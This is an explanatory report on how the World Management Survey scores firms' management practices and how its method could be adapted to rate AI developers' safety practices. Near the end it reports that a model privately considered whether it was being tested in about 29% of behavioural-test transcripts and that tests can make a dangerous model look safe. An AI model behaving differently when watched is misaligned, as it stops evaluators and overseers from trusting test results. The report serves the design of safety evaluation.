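Interviewers also ask for examples, because people may otherwise describe the official policy or what they would like to be true. For example, the interviewer first asks what a manager would do about a worker who couldn't do the job, and then asks for a recent case. If the firm has a strict policy but the manager has no recent case, the policy may not be enforced. Managers can make examples up, but inventing a case and answering follow-up questions about it takes more effort and nerve than ticking a box.

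The managers also don't know they are being scored. The interviewer says the conversation is about management practices, for "a piece of work", and never shows them the scoring grid. A manager who knew about the scores might try to give answers that score well, much as AI developers can write their safety frameworks to fit published criteria. Hiding the scoring would be much harder at a famous AI company than at a furniture factory.

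Interviewers speak to plant managers because they are, in Bloom and Van Reenen's words, "not so senior as to be detached from day-to-day operations", as a chief executive may be, and because junior staff may know only their own part of the shop floor. In hospitals, schools and shops, they speak to heads of clinical services, principals and store managers. This is the project's main protection against answers that are sincere but uninformed, a problem that can also make an executive's account of AI safety testing wrong. Interviewing plant managers also helps with recruitment, since a firm with several plants has several people who can answer.

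The order of the questions helps keep managers on the phone. Interviewers start with production methods, which few people mind discussing, and leave pay, promotions and firing until the end. If a manager takes offence at a question about firing people, the interviewer already has most of the answers.

The results of a method like this could still be biased if only well-run firms agreed to talk. In 2004, 54% of the firms the team contacted took part, a high rate for a voluntary business survey. The interviewers typically made more than six contacts to set up a single interview. They avoided the words "survey" and "research" because firms associate them with market research, which they usually refuse to take part in, and they never brought up the company's finances. Endorsements from the British Treasury and Germany's central bank also helped. The firms that took part were larger than those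 that didn't, but they were not significantly more productive.

### Getting consistent scores from interviewers

Interviewers can also distort the scores. One who knew that the furniture factory had just doubled its profits might score its Monday meetings generously, while one who knew it was close to bankruptcy might mark it down for the neglected whiteboard. The WMS therefore gives interviewers only the firm's name, telephone number and industry. The team chose medium-sized firms (the median firm in 2004 had 675 employees) partly because the business press seldom covers them. It also paid interviewers by the number of interviews they completed, which gave them little reason to spend time looking a company up.

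In what the economists call a double-blind interview, the manager doesn't know about the scoring, and the interviewer doesn't know how the firm performs. If interviewers knew which firms were profitable, they might give those firms higher marks, which would make a link between management scores and profits hard to interpret. The AI Safety Index has no similar safeguard against bias from what its reviewers already know about the companies.

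Even with blinding, a fluent talker may well come across as a better manager. Scoring also involves judgment. For both reasons, the WMS recruits interviewers with some knowledge of business, mostly business school graduate students, and gives them a week of intensive training followed by daily coaching.

The WMS also uses double scoring. A second person listens silently to the call and scores it, then compares notes with the interviewer. Bloom, Genakos and colleagues report that by 2012 the project had done this for almost three quarters of its interviews. If one listener gives the furniture factory a 2 and the other a 4, the team knows that someone has misread the grid or that the grid is unclear. Double scoring doesn't help if the manager has lied, because both listeners heard the same answers. The World Management Survey's *WMS Methodology* therefore lists a second interview with a different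 manager at some of the firms as a further check.

Some interviewers are harsher than others. The team can correct for this only if each interviewer does a lot of interviews, and in 2004 the average was over 50. Suppose one interviewer's scores average 0.3 points below everyone else's. Firms' overall scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.66, according to Bloom, Genakos and colleagues. If she has interviewed only three randomly chosen firms, her average could easily be off by 0.66/√3, or about 0.38 points, because of which firms she happened to get. After 50 interviews, the typical error falls to 0.66/√50, or about 0.09. A gap of 0.3 is then more than three times what chance would usually produce, so she is probably harsh and the economists can adjust for it.

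That adjustment could go wrong if she had interviewed only French firms, because they might really be worse managed. Interviewers therefore call firms in at least two countries, usually their own and either Britain or the United States. The economists can then check whether American firms score higher whatever the interviewer's nationality, and Bloom and colleagues found that they do.

Scores also depended on who was interviewed and when. In the 2004 wave, senior managers interviewed on a Friday morning got the highest scores on average, and junior managers interviewed on a Monday afternoon got the lowest. The team recorded the day, the hour, the length of the call, the manager's seniority and time in the job, and how reliable the interviewer thought the answers were. They then controlled for these factors in their statistical analysis, in effect comparing firms as if everyone had taken the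 call under the same conditions.

Adjusting for the weekday is uncontroversial, but adjusting for seniority is less clear-cut. If well-run firms tend to give their plants more senior managers, correcting for seniority removes a little of the real difference between firms along with the bias.

### Withholding the truth from managers

Managers agree to a WMS interview without knowing that it will be scored. Nobody lies to them about the subject of the conversation, but they might well have refused, or answered differently, if they had known about the scores. Bloom and Van Reenen openly treat this as deception, and Stanford University's Human Subjects Committee, which reviews research on people, approved it.

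They give three reasons for the approval. The deception was necessary to get unbiased answers. It was limited to the questions about management practices and ended when the team sent managers a debriefing pack after the interview. It posed no risk to the managers because the data were confidential.

The third ground is the hardest to apply to a public rating. The economists publish their data without the firms' names, so a manager who admits that the whiteboard is out of date can't embarrass the company. If a rater published named AI developers' scores, a candid answer could harm both the company and the person who gave it, and a debriefing afterwards would not undo that. The rater would have to get staff to agree in advance to being scored, or protect them in some other way.

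### Turning 18 scores into one index

The simplest summary of a firm is the average of its 18 scores, and the economists often use it to describe countries. For example, Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues (2007), in *Management Practice & Productivity*, give American firms an average of 3.25 and Indian firms 2.62. For statistical work they usually standardise each item first:

z = (firm's score − average score of all firms) / standard deviation of all firms' scores

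A z-score of 0 means the firm is average on that item, and +1 means it is one standard deviation above average. The index is the unweighted average of the z-scores. Later papers usually standardise that average again, so that one unit of the index is one standard deviation.

Here is an invented example with three items and two firms.

| Item | Average of all firms | Standard deviation | Firm A's score (z) | Firm B's score (z) |
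|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance tracking | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4 (+2.0) | 3 (0.0) |
| Difficulty of targets | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3 (0.0) | 4 (+1.0) |
| Promoting high performers | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3 (+0.5) | 3 (+0.5) |
| Average | | | 3.33 (+0.83) | 3.33 (+0.50) |

The two firms have the same raw average, but A scores higher once the items are on a common scale, because very few firms get a 4 for performance tracking, while a 4 for targets is fairly common. If the averages in the bottom row have a standard deviation of 0.8 across all firms, the final index is 0.83/0.8, or about 1.04, for A and 0.50/0.8, or about 0.63, for B.

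The economists weight every item equally. They also tried factor analysis, which derives the weights from the correlations between items, and got very similar results. Firms that do well on one practice tend to do well on the others, so changing the weights changes their scores little. Weights also mattered little in the comparison of ESG ratings.

A standardised index only compares firms with each other, so an index of 0 doesn't mean that a firm is managed well enough. If every firm improved by one point on every item, all the indices would stay the same. Such an index is fine for explaining why some firms are more productive than others, but the raw scores and their written descriptions would be more useful for judging whether AI developers are careful enough. An average and standard deviation from nine companies would also shift whenever a company joined or left.

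### How managers rated their own firms

In the wave the WMS team reported in 2007, which covered more than 4,000 firms, interviewers ended by asking managers for a self-rating of how well managed their firm was overall, on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked managers to leave out their own performance so that modesty wouldn't lower the ratings.

Bloom and colleagues write that the answers were "not well-correlated" with the interviewers' scores or with the firm's business performance. This held in every region and among both well and badly managed firms. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) make a stronger claim in *Does Management Really Work?*, reporting that 79% of organisations claimed above-average management and that these self-scores had no correlation with the assessed scores or performance. Neither passage gives a coefficient, so it is unclear whether the relationship was weak or absent.

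The 79% figure is weaker evidence of overrating than it may seem, because in a group with a few terrible firms, well over half can truthfully claim to be better than average. But managers' opinions of their firms would be uninformative even if only half had claimed to be above average, if their firms were no better than the rest. A buyer or regulator who used the self-ratings to choose between two factories would have done little better than by tossing a coin.

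The economists think most firms never compare their management with accepted good practice, or even with that of other firms in their industry, so managers can overrate their own firms without lying. The managers had just spent most of an hour describing their practices, often in enough detail for a stranger to score them, but they had little idea how those practices compared with what happens elsewhere. An AI developer's safety staff could likewise know their own testing well and their competitors' only vaguely.

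The result could also have arisen because one broad question is a cruder measure than 18 specific ones, and would probably have tracked performance less well whoever answered it. The finding is good evidence against asking people for an overall grade, but some of what they report about their own workplace may still be trustworthy, as a later survey by the US Census Bureau suggests.

### Cheaper versions of the method

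The WMS is expensive because its interviewers must be skilled and complete about two interviews a day, spending most of their time trying to reach people. Published estimates of the cost per interview range from $150 in 2012 to $400–$500 in 2016.

The economists and the Census Bureau designed a closed questionnaire on similar topics, the Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS). The bureau sent it to manufacturing plants alongside an annual survey that they must answer by law. Plants report how often they track their performance indicators by choosing from a list of answers that runs from "hourly" to "never". The 2010 edition cost about $1.2 million for 35,000 responses. The comparison below is from Bloom and colleagues.

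| | WMS | MOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Open, by telephone | Closed, by mail or e-mail |
| Who chooses the score | The interviewer | The respondent's own answer determines it |
| Accuracy, in the economists' judgment | High | Medium |
| Response rate | About 40% | About 80% |
| Cost per response | $400–500 | About $35 |

The ratings for accuracy are based mainly on the argument that an interviewer can probe. A MOPS respondent can misread a question, rush through the form or pick the answer that sounds best, and nobody will follow up. The furniture manager might tick "hourly" because the software records every chair, even though people look at the numbers once a week. But this advantage is hard to see in the data. Repeated measurements agree about equally well under the two methods, and plants with higher MOPS scores also tend to be more productive.

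MOPS is entirely self-reported, so its success is a reason not to dismiss self-reports altogether. Its questions cover facts a plant manager knows, such as how often someone checks an indicator, and require no knowledge of other firms. Respondents also have little to gain from flattering answers, since the bureau won't publish a ranking of their plants. By contrast, an AI developer that answers the AI Safety Index's questionnaire knows its answers will influence a public grade.

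The high response rate would be equally hard to reproduce with AI developers. Bloom and colleagues expect few replies to a closed questionnaire without a statistics agency behind it, and four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index did not answer its questionnaire. A non-profit, unlike a government, could not make such a questionnaire compulsory.

MOPS costs little per plant because the expense of designing it is spread over tens of thousands of plants, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Ten interviews at each of nine companies would cost $45,000 at $500 per interview. Interviewers who understand AI safety would charge more than business students, but even at ten times the price the total would be $450,000, well under half the cost of the 2010 MOPS. The main obstacle to interviewing AI developers is getting access.

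Another variant, the Development WMS, keeps the open questions but requires less expertise from interviewers. Renata Lemos and Daniela Scur built it for schools and hospitals in poorer countries, where skilled interviewers are hard to find and many organisations would score close to 1 on the original grid. Their grid is so detailed that it is almost a checklist, and interviewers can learn to use it in a week. They first tried it in primary schools in Andhra Pradesh, India, and teams have since used it in countries including Mexico, Colombia and Tanzania.

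For the furniture factory's item, a grid of this kind might have separate lines (invented here) for whether managers look at the figures at least weekly, whether the figures cover quality as well as output, and whether workers see them. Two interviewers would then have less room to disagree, and the factory would get credit for exactly the parts it does. The extra detail also separates weak organisations from very weak ones, which the original scale tends to lump together. But the people who write the grid have to anticipate more of the answers. If a factory keeps workers informed in a good way that nobody had thought of, such as the napkins, an interviewer using the original grid can recognise it, but a checklist may have no line for it.

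## How the management scores were tested

The economists behind the WMS tested the reliability of its scores by repeating parts of the measurement. They tested validity by comparing the scores with factory visits, company accounts and hospital deaths, and some of them also ran an experiment.

### Agreement between listeners and between managers

The reliability tests differ in how much of the measurement the team repeated.

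| Test | What changed | What stayed the same | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double scoring of one interview | The person scoring | Conversation, manager, plant, firm | 0.887 |
| Second interview at 64 firms (2004 wave) | Interviewer, manager and usually plant | Firm | 0.734 |
| Second interview at 222 firms (later figure) | Interviewer, manager and plant | Firm | 0.51 |

The correlation of 0.887 means that two people who hear the same conversation rank firms in nearly the same order, so the scoring grid is clear enough to use. It doesn't show that the manager's answers were accurate or that both listeners were equally strict, since the correlation would be the same if one of them scored every firm half a point lower.

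The repeat interviews are a much harder test. A second interviewer independently called a second manager at the same firm, typically at another plant. In the 2004 wave, the two scores had a correlation of 0.734. Bloom and Van Reenen also found that very high and very low scores were about as repeatable as those in the middle, so a firm's score below 2 was probably not just the result of interviewing a pessimistic manager.

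The later, larger sample gave only 0.51. By a standard calculation, the 95% range is roughly 0.60 to 0.83 for the early figure and 0.41 to 0.60 for the later one, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Bloom and colleagues don't explain it in their 2012 overview. Anyone planning a similar instrument should expect a figure closer to 0.51.

Averaging scores over many practices removes only part of the measurement error. Bloom and Van Reenen attribute 42% of the variation in scores on a single practice to measurement error, and 25% of the variation in firms' overall averages. If the errors on the 18 practices had been unrelated, averaging would have removed nearly all of them, so something must raise or lower all the scores in an interview together. It could be a manager who describes everything generously, a lenient interviewer, or a plant that really is better run than its sister plant.

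More questions for the same manager would do little about this, but more interviews would. If single interviews at a firm correlate at r, the average of k interviews should correlate with the average of k others at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.51, that gives about 0.68 for two interviews and 0.81 for four.

### How much of the disagreement is real

Two plants in the same firm can be run differently, and accurate interviews at each should then give different scores. The repeat interviews can't separate these differences from error, because both the manager and the plant changed between interviews.

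In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) used a mistake by the US Census Bureau to estimate the error in scores from MOPS, the bureau's closed questionnaire. In the 2010 edition, the bureau sent reminders to some plants that had already replied, and about 500 of them returned a second form from a different person. Both people were describing the same plant within about three months, so their disagreement must be error, which made up 45% of the variation in scores.

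After removing that error, the economists looked at firms with two or more plants. On average, 58% of the remaining variation in scores was between firms and 42% was between plants of the same firm. Most of the variation within firms came from large companies whose plants are in different industries and places. In firms with exactly two plants, only about 10% of the variation was within the firm.

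These figures allow a rough estimate of the error in WMS scores, since the median WMS firm also has two plants. A correlation of 0.51 means that differences between firms account for 51% of the variation in scores. If 90% of the real variation is between firms and 10% is within them, as in the two-plant firms, real differences between sister plants account for about 5 points and error for the other 44. If the split is 58 to 42, sister plants account for 37 points and error for only 12. But double scoring suggests that scorers alone contribute about 11 points of error, so the second split would leave almost none from managers who describe similar plants differently. The first split is therefore more plausible, and most of the gap between 0.51 and perfect agreement is probably noise. The estimate is rough because it applies results from a tick-box form to telephone interviews.

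### Visits to factories

Two managers could still agree because they both repeat the company line. One way to check is to go to the factory.

Bloom and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Grous visited 23 British aerospace firms. He gave the plant manager the usual telephone interview, then interviewed up to three other people face to face: the chief executive or managing director, another manager and a shop-floor worker. The scores from the visits correlated with the telephone scores at 0.89. This is encouraging, especially because a shop-floor worker has less reason than a manager to defend the official version and aerospace is closer to AI development than furniture is.

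The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Grous carried out both halves of the comparison, so his impression from one could have influenced the other. With 23 firms, the true correlation could also plausibly be as low as 0.75.

In India, a separate team of Accenture consultants evaluated practices during factory visits. Their evaluations had a much lower correlation with the management scores, 0.404, according to the 2014 review by Bloom and colleagues. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in 13. Together, the two results suggest that telephone answers are somewhat related to what a visitor finds, but they don't establish how closely.

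### The productivity regression

The economists could check the scores against firms' accounts, which came from separate databases and didn't depend on anyone's impression of the firm. If the scores reflected only how managers talked about their firms, they should have had no relationship with the accounts.

The simplest comparison, between scores and sales, would mislead, because large firms sell more whether or not they are well run. Bloom and Van Reenen therefore estimated how much a firm produces from a given set of inputs. Without the subscripts for firm, year and country, their equation is:

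y = αₗl + αₖk + αₙn + βM + γ′Z + u

- y is the logarithm of the firm's sales, adjusted for inflation.
- l, k and n are the logarithms of its labour, its capital (such as machinery) and the materials it buys. Each α is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when that input rises by 1%.
- M is the management index, the average of the firm's 18 z-scores.
- Z stands for other things that may affect productivity, such as workers' education and hours, the firm's age, its industry and its country. γ contains a coefficient for each of them.
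- u is whatever the other terms fail to explain, including luck.

The key coefficient is β. Because y is a logarithm, a β of 0.04 means that a firm one point higher on the index sells about 4% more than a firm with the same inputs and characteristics. Suppose two furniture factories have the same number of workers, equally good machines and the same supply of wood, but one scores a point higher. If the lower-scoring factory sells $10 million of chairs a year, we would expect the other to sell about $10.4 million.

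Bloom and Van Reenen estimated the equation for 709 firms, using accounts from 1994 to 2004. When they controlled only for labour, country and year, β was 0.075. Adding capital and materials cut it to 0.039, since well-managed firms also tend to have more equipment. Controlling for industry, education and the other characteristics lowered it to 0.032. It rose to 0.040 when they adjusted for who conducted the interview, the day of the week and similar conditions, as one would expect if the adjustment removed some noise. The standard error of the last estimate is 0.012, so a true value of zero is very unlikely.

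One index point is about the gap between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of management. The corresponding gap in productivity is 32%, and Bloom and Van Reenen calculate that management scores account for between 10% and 23% of it. That is a large share for a score based on one phone call, though most of the productivity gap comes from other factors.

Tested one at a time, 13 of the 18 management practices had a statistically significant link with productivity at the lenient 10% level. The economists kept all 18 because choosing items by how well they fit the data would have come close to data mining.

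### Profit and survival

Later samples are larger, and they allow a better test of survival in particular.

| Outcome | 2004 wave, per index point | WMS firms to 2010, per point on the 1–5 scale | MOPS plants, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, given all inputs | About 4% higher | Not estimated with materials included | About 4% higher |
| Return on capital | About 2.5 percentage points higher | About 2 percentage points higher | Not measured this way |
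| Failure or closure | Lower, but only eight bankruptcies | 1.1 percentage points lower; average 2.4% | 3.1 percentage points lower over five years; average 11.8% |

The survival result from 2004 was statistically significant, but eight bankruptcies in a year are too few to support much of a conclusion. If two of those firms had found a lender, the estimate might have been quite different. In MOPS, which covers about 32,000 plants for this test, the link between management scores and survival is clear.

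MOPS also lets researchers compare plants that share an owner. Bloom and colleagues found that the better-scoring plants within a firm were more productive and less likely to close. A good brand or a talented chief executive can't easily explain the difference, because plants in the same firm share both.

*The International Empirics of Management*, by Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues, found the same pattern outside America. Manufacturers with higher scores on similar closed questionnaires had higher productivity in all 14 countries studied, though the relationship was noisy in some, including China.

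Success may bias managers' answers. A manager whose factory has just had a record year may describe everything about it favorably, and scores would then correlate with performance even if management practices had no effect on it. Bloom and Van Reenen reasoned that people's answers respond more to recent improvement than to steadily good performance, so this bias should have tied scores to recent productivity growth. They found no significant link, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest bias.

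### Heart attacks

The hospital version of the WMS is the closest precedent for a safety rating, because its outcome is whether people die.

Bloom and colleagues give several reasons why heart attacks make a good test. An ambulance usually takes the patient to the nearest hospital, so good hospitals can't attract the healthier cases. Hospitals record deaths accurately. Treatment also depends on many people and processes working together, which is what management practices are supposed to improve. Researchers then adjust the death rates for risk, meaning how ill each hospital's patients were to begin with.

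In a 2010 study of 100 British hospitals, Bloom, Carol Propper and colleagues interviewed 161 managers and doctors in cardiology and orthopaedics departments. According to the 2014 review by Bloom and colleagues, a management score one standard deviation higher was associated with a death rate about one percentage point lower among heart-attack patients, for example 16% instead of 17%. Hospitals with higher scores also had better survival after general surgery. A team led by Amitabh Chandra found that American hospitals with higher scores had better heart-attack survival too, and later work found the same link in Sweden and Canada.

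The studies didn't assign management practices to hospitals at random. A well-run hospital may also attract better cardiologists, and the cardiologists may be what saves the patients. But the scores were related to an outcome that patients care about and managers can't easily exaggerate, which answers the common objection that scoring practices only rewards tidy administration.

### Why a correlation isn't enough

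A rating can help an insurer predict which firms will fail even if the practices it scores have no effect on whether they fail. But a company that changes its practices because of its rating needs the changes to have an effect, and so does a regulator that requires them.

The link between scores and performance could arise in at least three ways. Good practices may raise productivity. Productive firms may have more money to spend on consultants and training, which is reverse causation. A third factor, such as educated staff, may improve both practices and productivity.

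Following firms over time removes the effect of any third factor that stays constant. When Bloom and colleagues compared changes in a firm's score with changes in its sales per worker, the coefficient was still statistically significant, but it was 0.047, against 0.233 when they compared different firms. The drop could mean that most of the original link came from fixed features of the firms, or that changes in a noisy score over a few years are mostly noise. There isn't enough information in these data to determine which explanation is right.

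In the 2007 paper, Bloom and Van Reenen also used competition and inheritance by eldest sons, both of which predict management scores, to isolate differences in management that productivity had not caused. This gave a β of 0.216, about five times the ordinary estimate. But the higher figure is right only if competition and inheritance affect productivity only through management. They call that a very strong assumption, and it is hard to believe for competition, which can push firms to improve in many ways.

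### The experiment in Indian textile plants

A team from Stanford University and the World Bank, which included Bloom, avoided these problems by choosing at random which plants to help. They worked with 28 large textile plants near Mumbai. Accenture gave the treatment plants free advice on adopting practices of the kind the WMS measures: using formal systems to monitor output, inputs and defects, setting short- and long-run targets, and regularly appraising employees. The other plants served as a control group. The firms didn't know that there were two groups.

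Because the treated plants were chosen at random, they were not systematically richer, luckier or better staffed at the start. Reverse causation can't explain a difference that appeared after the treatment.

Productivity in the treated plants rose by an average of 18% according to the 2012 overview, and by about 20% according to the 2014 review. The gain took several months to appear, as the plants gradually adopted the new practices. Profits rose by an average of $325,000 in the first year, more than the roughly $200,000 the consulting would have cost at market prices.

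The treated plants' management scores rose by about two standard deviations of the original spread between plants, so the 20% gain works out to about 10% per standard deviation. Bloom and colleagues note that this lies between their estimates from comparing different firms and those from following the same firm over time, so the correlations in the survey data are at least in the right range.

Plants were also more likely to adopt the practices when business was bad. If that happens elsewhere, some firms with good practices would have adopted them because they were struggling, and the survey correlations would understate the benefit. The usual concern about reverse causation is the opposite, that success leads firms to adopt good practices and the correlations overstate the benefit.

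The 18% comes from only 28 factories in one industry, so it should not be applied elsewhere. The plants also got months of attention from skilled consultants, who may have helped in ways the score doesn't capture. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) reports that, in a follow-up eight years later, the most important reason practices had deteriorated in treated plants was the departure of the plant manager. A good score may therefore reflect practices that one person maintains, and could go out of date when that person leaves.

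Trials in very small businesses have had mixed results. Dean Karlan, Ryan Knight and Christopher Udry surveyed 11 studies and found some gains, some losses and several cases of no clear effect. In their own trial with tailors in Ghana, neither business advice nor free cash raised profits. Formal monitoring is probably of little use to a tailor who works alone, so the benefit of the practices may depend on who adopts them. The advisers in these trials were also usually local firms that taught different things, such as pricing and marketing.

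### Whether the best practice is the same everywhere

The WMS grid treats a 5 as better than a 3 at any firm. Many organisational economists and management scholars disagree. Their view, called contingency theory, is that firms adopt different practices because they face different circumstances, so a firm with a low score may have the practices that suit it best.

The WMS, for example, gives a low score to a firm that promotes people purely on length of service. But if promotion depends on a supervisor's opinion, employees may spend their time courting the supervisor, and if it depends on measured output, they may neglect work that isn't measured. Where these problems are bad enough, promoting by seniority could be more productive, even though it ignores ability.

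Bloom and colleagues compared the two views using more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. If every firm had already chosen the practices that suited it, firms with higher scores should not generally have performed better. In a simple version of this theory, performance would peak somewhere in the middle of the scale, but they found that it kept rising with the score. Firms facing more competition also had higher scores, as one would expect if competition drives badly managed firms to improve or close. The economists describe the simple version they tested as extremely stylised, and accept that a subtler one might fit better.

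The Indian experiment is more direct evidence against contingency theory, because persuading the plants to change their management practices raised their productivity and profits. The theory implies that the plants had low scores because their existing practices suited them, so changing those practices should have done harm.

The economists' own data show that circumstances still matter. Industries that depend on expensive machinery are relatively stronger on monitoring and targets, while those that spend more on research are relatively stronger on managing people. The size of the link between management and productivity also varies a good deal between industries. Bloom and colleagues estimated the link separately for 86 American manufacturing industries and, after a statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards the average, found it positive in all of them.

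The clearest counterexample comes from the Nigerian civil service, where Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger applied the WMS method and compared the scores with the outcomes of 4,721 projects, such as dams, roads and boreholes. Organisations with higher management scores were less likely to complete their projects, while those that gave staff more autonomy were more likely to. Rasul and Rogger think that close monitoring demotivated people who already wanted to do the job well.

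Some practices, such as collecting information before making decisions, seem good almost everywhere, while the value of others seems to depend on the work and the people. A scoring grid has to be tested in each new setting, because higher scores can go with better performance in one setting and worse performance in another.

### Whether the score really measures the staff

Firms with good management practices might perform well because they have good employees, rather than because of the practices. To examine this, Bender, Bloom and colleagues linked the WMS scores of 361 German firms to the earnings records of about 250,000 people who had worked there (*Management Practices, Workforce Selection, and Productivity*, 2018).

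They needed a measure of ability that went beyond education, and took it from pay. Their method divides the logarithm of a worker's wage into parts:

log wage = worker's own component + employer's premium + effects of experience and year + remainder

The method separates the first two parts by comparing the pay of people who change jobs. If someone earns more than colleagues at every employer, it attributes the difference to the person, and if everyone's pay rises on joining a particular firm, it attributes the rise to the firm. The economists used the person's part as the measure of ability and treated the best-paid quarter of each firm's employees as its managers.

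Controlling for employees' ability and pay reduced the link between management scores and productivity by 30% to 50%, depending on what else the economists controlled for. In the 30% estimate, the average ability of all employees explained only about 3% of the link. Managers' ability explained about 13%, and the higher wages that well-managed firms pay people of a given ability explained about another 13%.

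Between 50% and 70% of the link remains after allowing for who works at the firm. Some of the other 30% to 50% probably also reflects good practices, because attracting and keeping good people is one of the things the WMS scores. Bender and colleagues found that firms with higher scores hired abler workers and were less likely to lay off or dismiss their most skilled ones. The study doesn't show how much of the 30% to 50% this explains, and its main productivity estimates use only 229 firms.

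### Strategy and innovation

The WMS does not measure strategy or innovation, so a firm that runs its factory well could score highly while making something nobody wants. The practices that earn a high score could even reduce creativity, if close monitoring discourages people from trying things that might fail.

Bloom and colleagues reply that efficient organisation could just as well help a research laboratory, and that firms with higher scores tend to do more research and hold more patents. But this is another correlation, and successful inventors may simply have more money to spend on good management. In the 2012 overview, the economists called it an open question whether high scores help, harm or make no difference to innovation.

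### What carries over to research-heavy firms

The link with productivity seems to extend to firms that do a lot of research. In the Census Bureau data, Bloom and colleagues found that the link was stronger in industries with high research spending or many patents, though they had expected it might be weaker. In the smaller 2004 sample, adding research spending to the productivity equation lowered the management coefficient only from 0.046 to 0.043, so good management was not just a sign that a firm had better technology.

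These results still come from factories. The plants belong to industries that do a lot of research, but the questions concern production, and the outcome is how much the plant makes. The results therefore offer little guidance on running a team whose product is a new idea. The economists also left open the effect on innovation, which matters more to an AI developer than to a furniture maker.

The 18 practices should not carry over to safety unchanged. Bloom and colleagues explain the case against rewarding measured performance with the example of managers who neglect safety maintenance because output is easier to observe. An AI developer with demanding launch targets and large bonuses for meeting them could score well on the WMS and still give its safety team too little time to test. The hospital studies are a better model because they compared the scores with harm. But hospitals treat enough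 heart attacks for researchers to compare death rates, and AI developers have no equivalent.

The reliability figures may also be too high for a company with many separate teams. The WMS covers medium-sized firms partly because one or two plant managers can't speak for a very large one. In American companies with 150 or more plants, only about 35% of the real variation in management was between companies, with the rest between plants of the same company. If an AI developer's research teams differ as much as those plants do, even an accurate interview with the head of one team will provide little information about the others.

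## Choosing the safety practices to score and writing the scale

A rating of AI developers modelled on the WMS would need its own list of practices and scoring grid. No one seems to have published a proposal for such a rating, and searches of the web and of research preprints in December 2026 found nothing that applies the WMS method to AI developers.

The closest existing effort is an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, developed it with Coventry University. It asks what concerns staff are aware of, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Staff can book an interview instead. But AIWI says it does "not compare or rank companies", and respondents don't have to name their employer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public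 information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but it also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

### What makes a practice worth scoring

A practice belongs on the list if people broadly agree that more of it is better, staff can describe it from their daily work, companies differ in how much they do it, and it is hard to fake.

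The WMS leaves out topics such as pricing because of the agreement test. Scur and colleagues say these are harder to judge "on a strictly increasing scale". For AI developers, the clearest topic to leave out is whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Some experts think this makes AI safer because outsiders can study the model, and others think it is reckless because the company can't take the model back. The two groups would score the same decision at opposite ends of the scale. Military contracts and the decision whether to build more capable models at all raise the same problem. The drawback of leaving these topics out is that a developer could score 5 on every item while pursuing a strategy that many experts consider dangerous.

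Staff also have to know the answer. An engineer knows how she got access to the newest model, but probably not how the board decides what level of risk is acceptable, so if asked about that she would only repeat the company's official position. Many of SaferAI's 65 criteria for safety frameworks fail this test, because they describe what a document should contain.

An item on which every company gets the same score can't help to rank them. Asking whether a company red-teams its models would have been of little use even in 2023, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all did it. Asking how long the red team had and what happened to its findings might reveal differences between them. Only pilot interviews can show which items reveal such differences. But if every company scored 1 on an important practice, the item would be worth keeping, because readers should know that the whole industry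 lacks it.

One question in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey has answers that are easy to fake. It listed five elements of an emergency response capability, such as a tested ability to return to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours, and asked companies to tick those they had. Z.ai ticked all five, including a full live drill in the past year, while OpenAI described its arrangements in a few paragraphs and Anthropic gave links to documents. Z.ai may well have done everything it ticked, but a company that had done nothing could have ticked the same boxes. An interviewer would ask who ran the last drill, how long it took to switch models and what went wrong. Several employees would have to agree on a story to fake good answers to those questions.

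Some practices, such as protecting models from theft, pass most of the tests but fail one badly. Almost everyone wants developers to protect their models, and good protection is expensive, but the employees who know most about it shouldn't describe it to a stranger. Theft protection stays on the list because a theft could do so much damage. The questions can cover how staff get access to the weights and leave out how the defences work.

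### Twelve practices

| Practice | What a company with a high score does |
|---|---|
| Checks before internal use | Tests a new model before most staff can use it |
| Checks before release | Tests the version it will release, with enough time to act on the results |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities | Gives testers the tools, time and skill to find the most a model can do |
| Authority to delay a release | Lets someone outside the launch team hold a model back |
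| Response to warning signs | Changes its plans when a test goes badly |
| Follow-up of incidents and near misses | Finds the causes, fixes them and checks the fixes |
| Monitoring of AI agents inside the company | Reviews what agents do on its own systems, and acts on it |
| Security of model weights | Gives few people access, and removes it when they no longer need it |
| Staff able to object | Answers objections on their merits, at no cost to those who raise them |
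| Staff and computing power for safety | Gives safety teams what they need, even when other teams want it too |
| Changes to safety rules under deadline pressure | Changes rules for stated reasons, and not to meet a launch date |
| Emergency rehearsals | Practises withdrawing or restricting a model |

The list includes checks before internal use because companies use their best models before anyone else can, for weeks or months according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Developers also differ on this item, by their own accounts. In answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), xAI said that external safety tests came before broad internal use, and OpenAI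 said they came after.

Nearly every list of good practice includes testing before release, so that item has to measure how well companies test. For example, the model a company tests may differ slightly from the one it releases. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that they had released the version they tested. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests. The summary published with the model did not mention those changes.

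Tests can also make a dangerous model look safe, because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model behaved differently under test. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. A company that ignores this problem may get reassuring results more easily than one that works on it.

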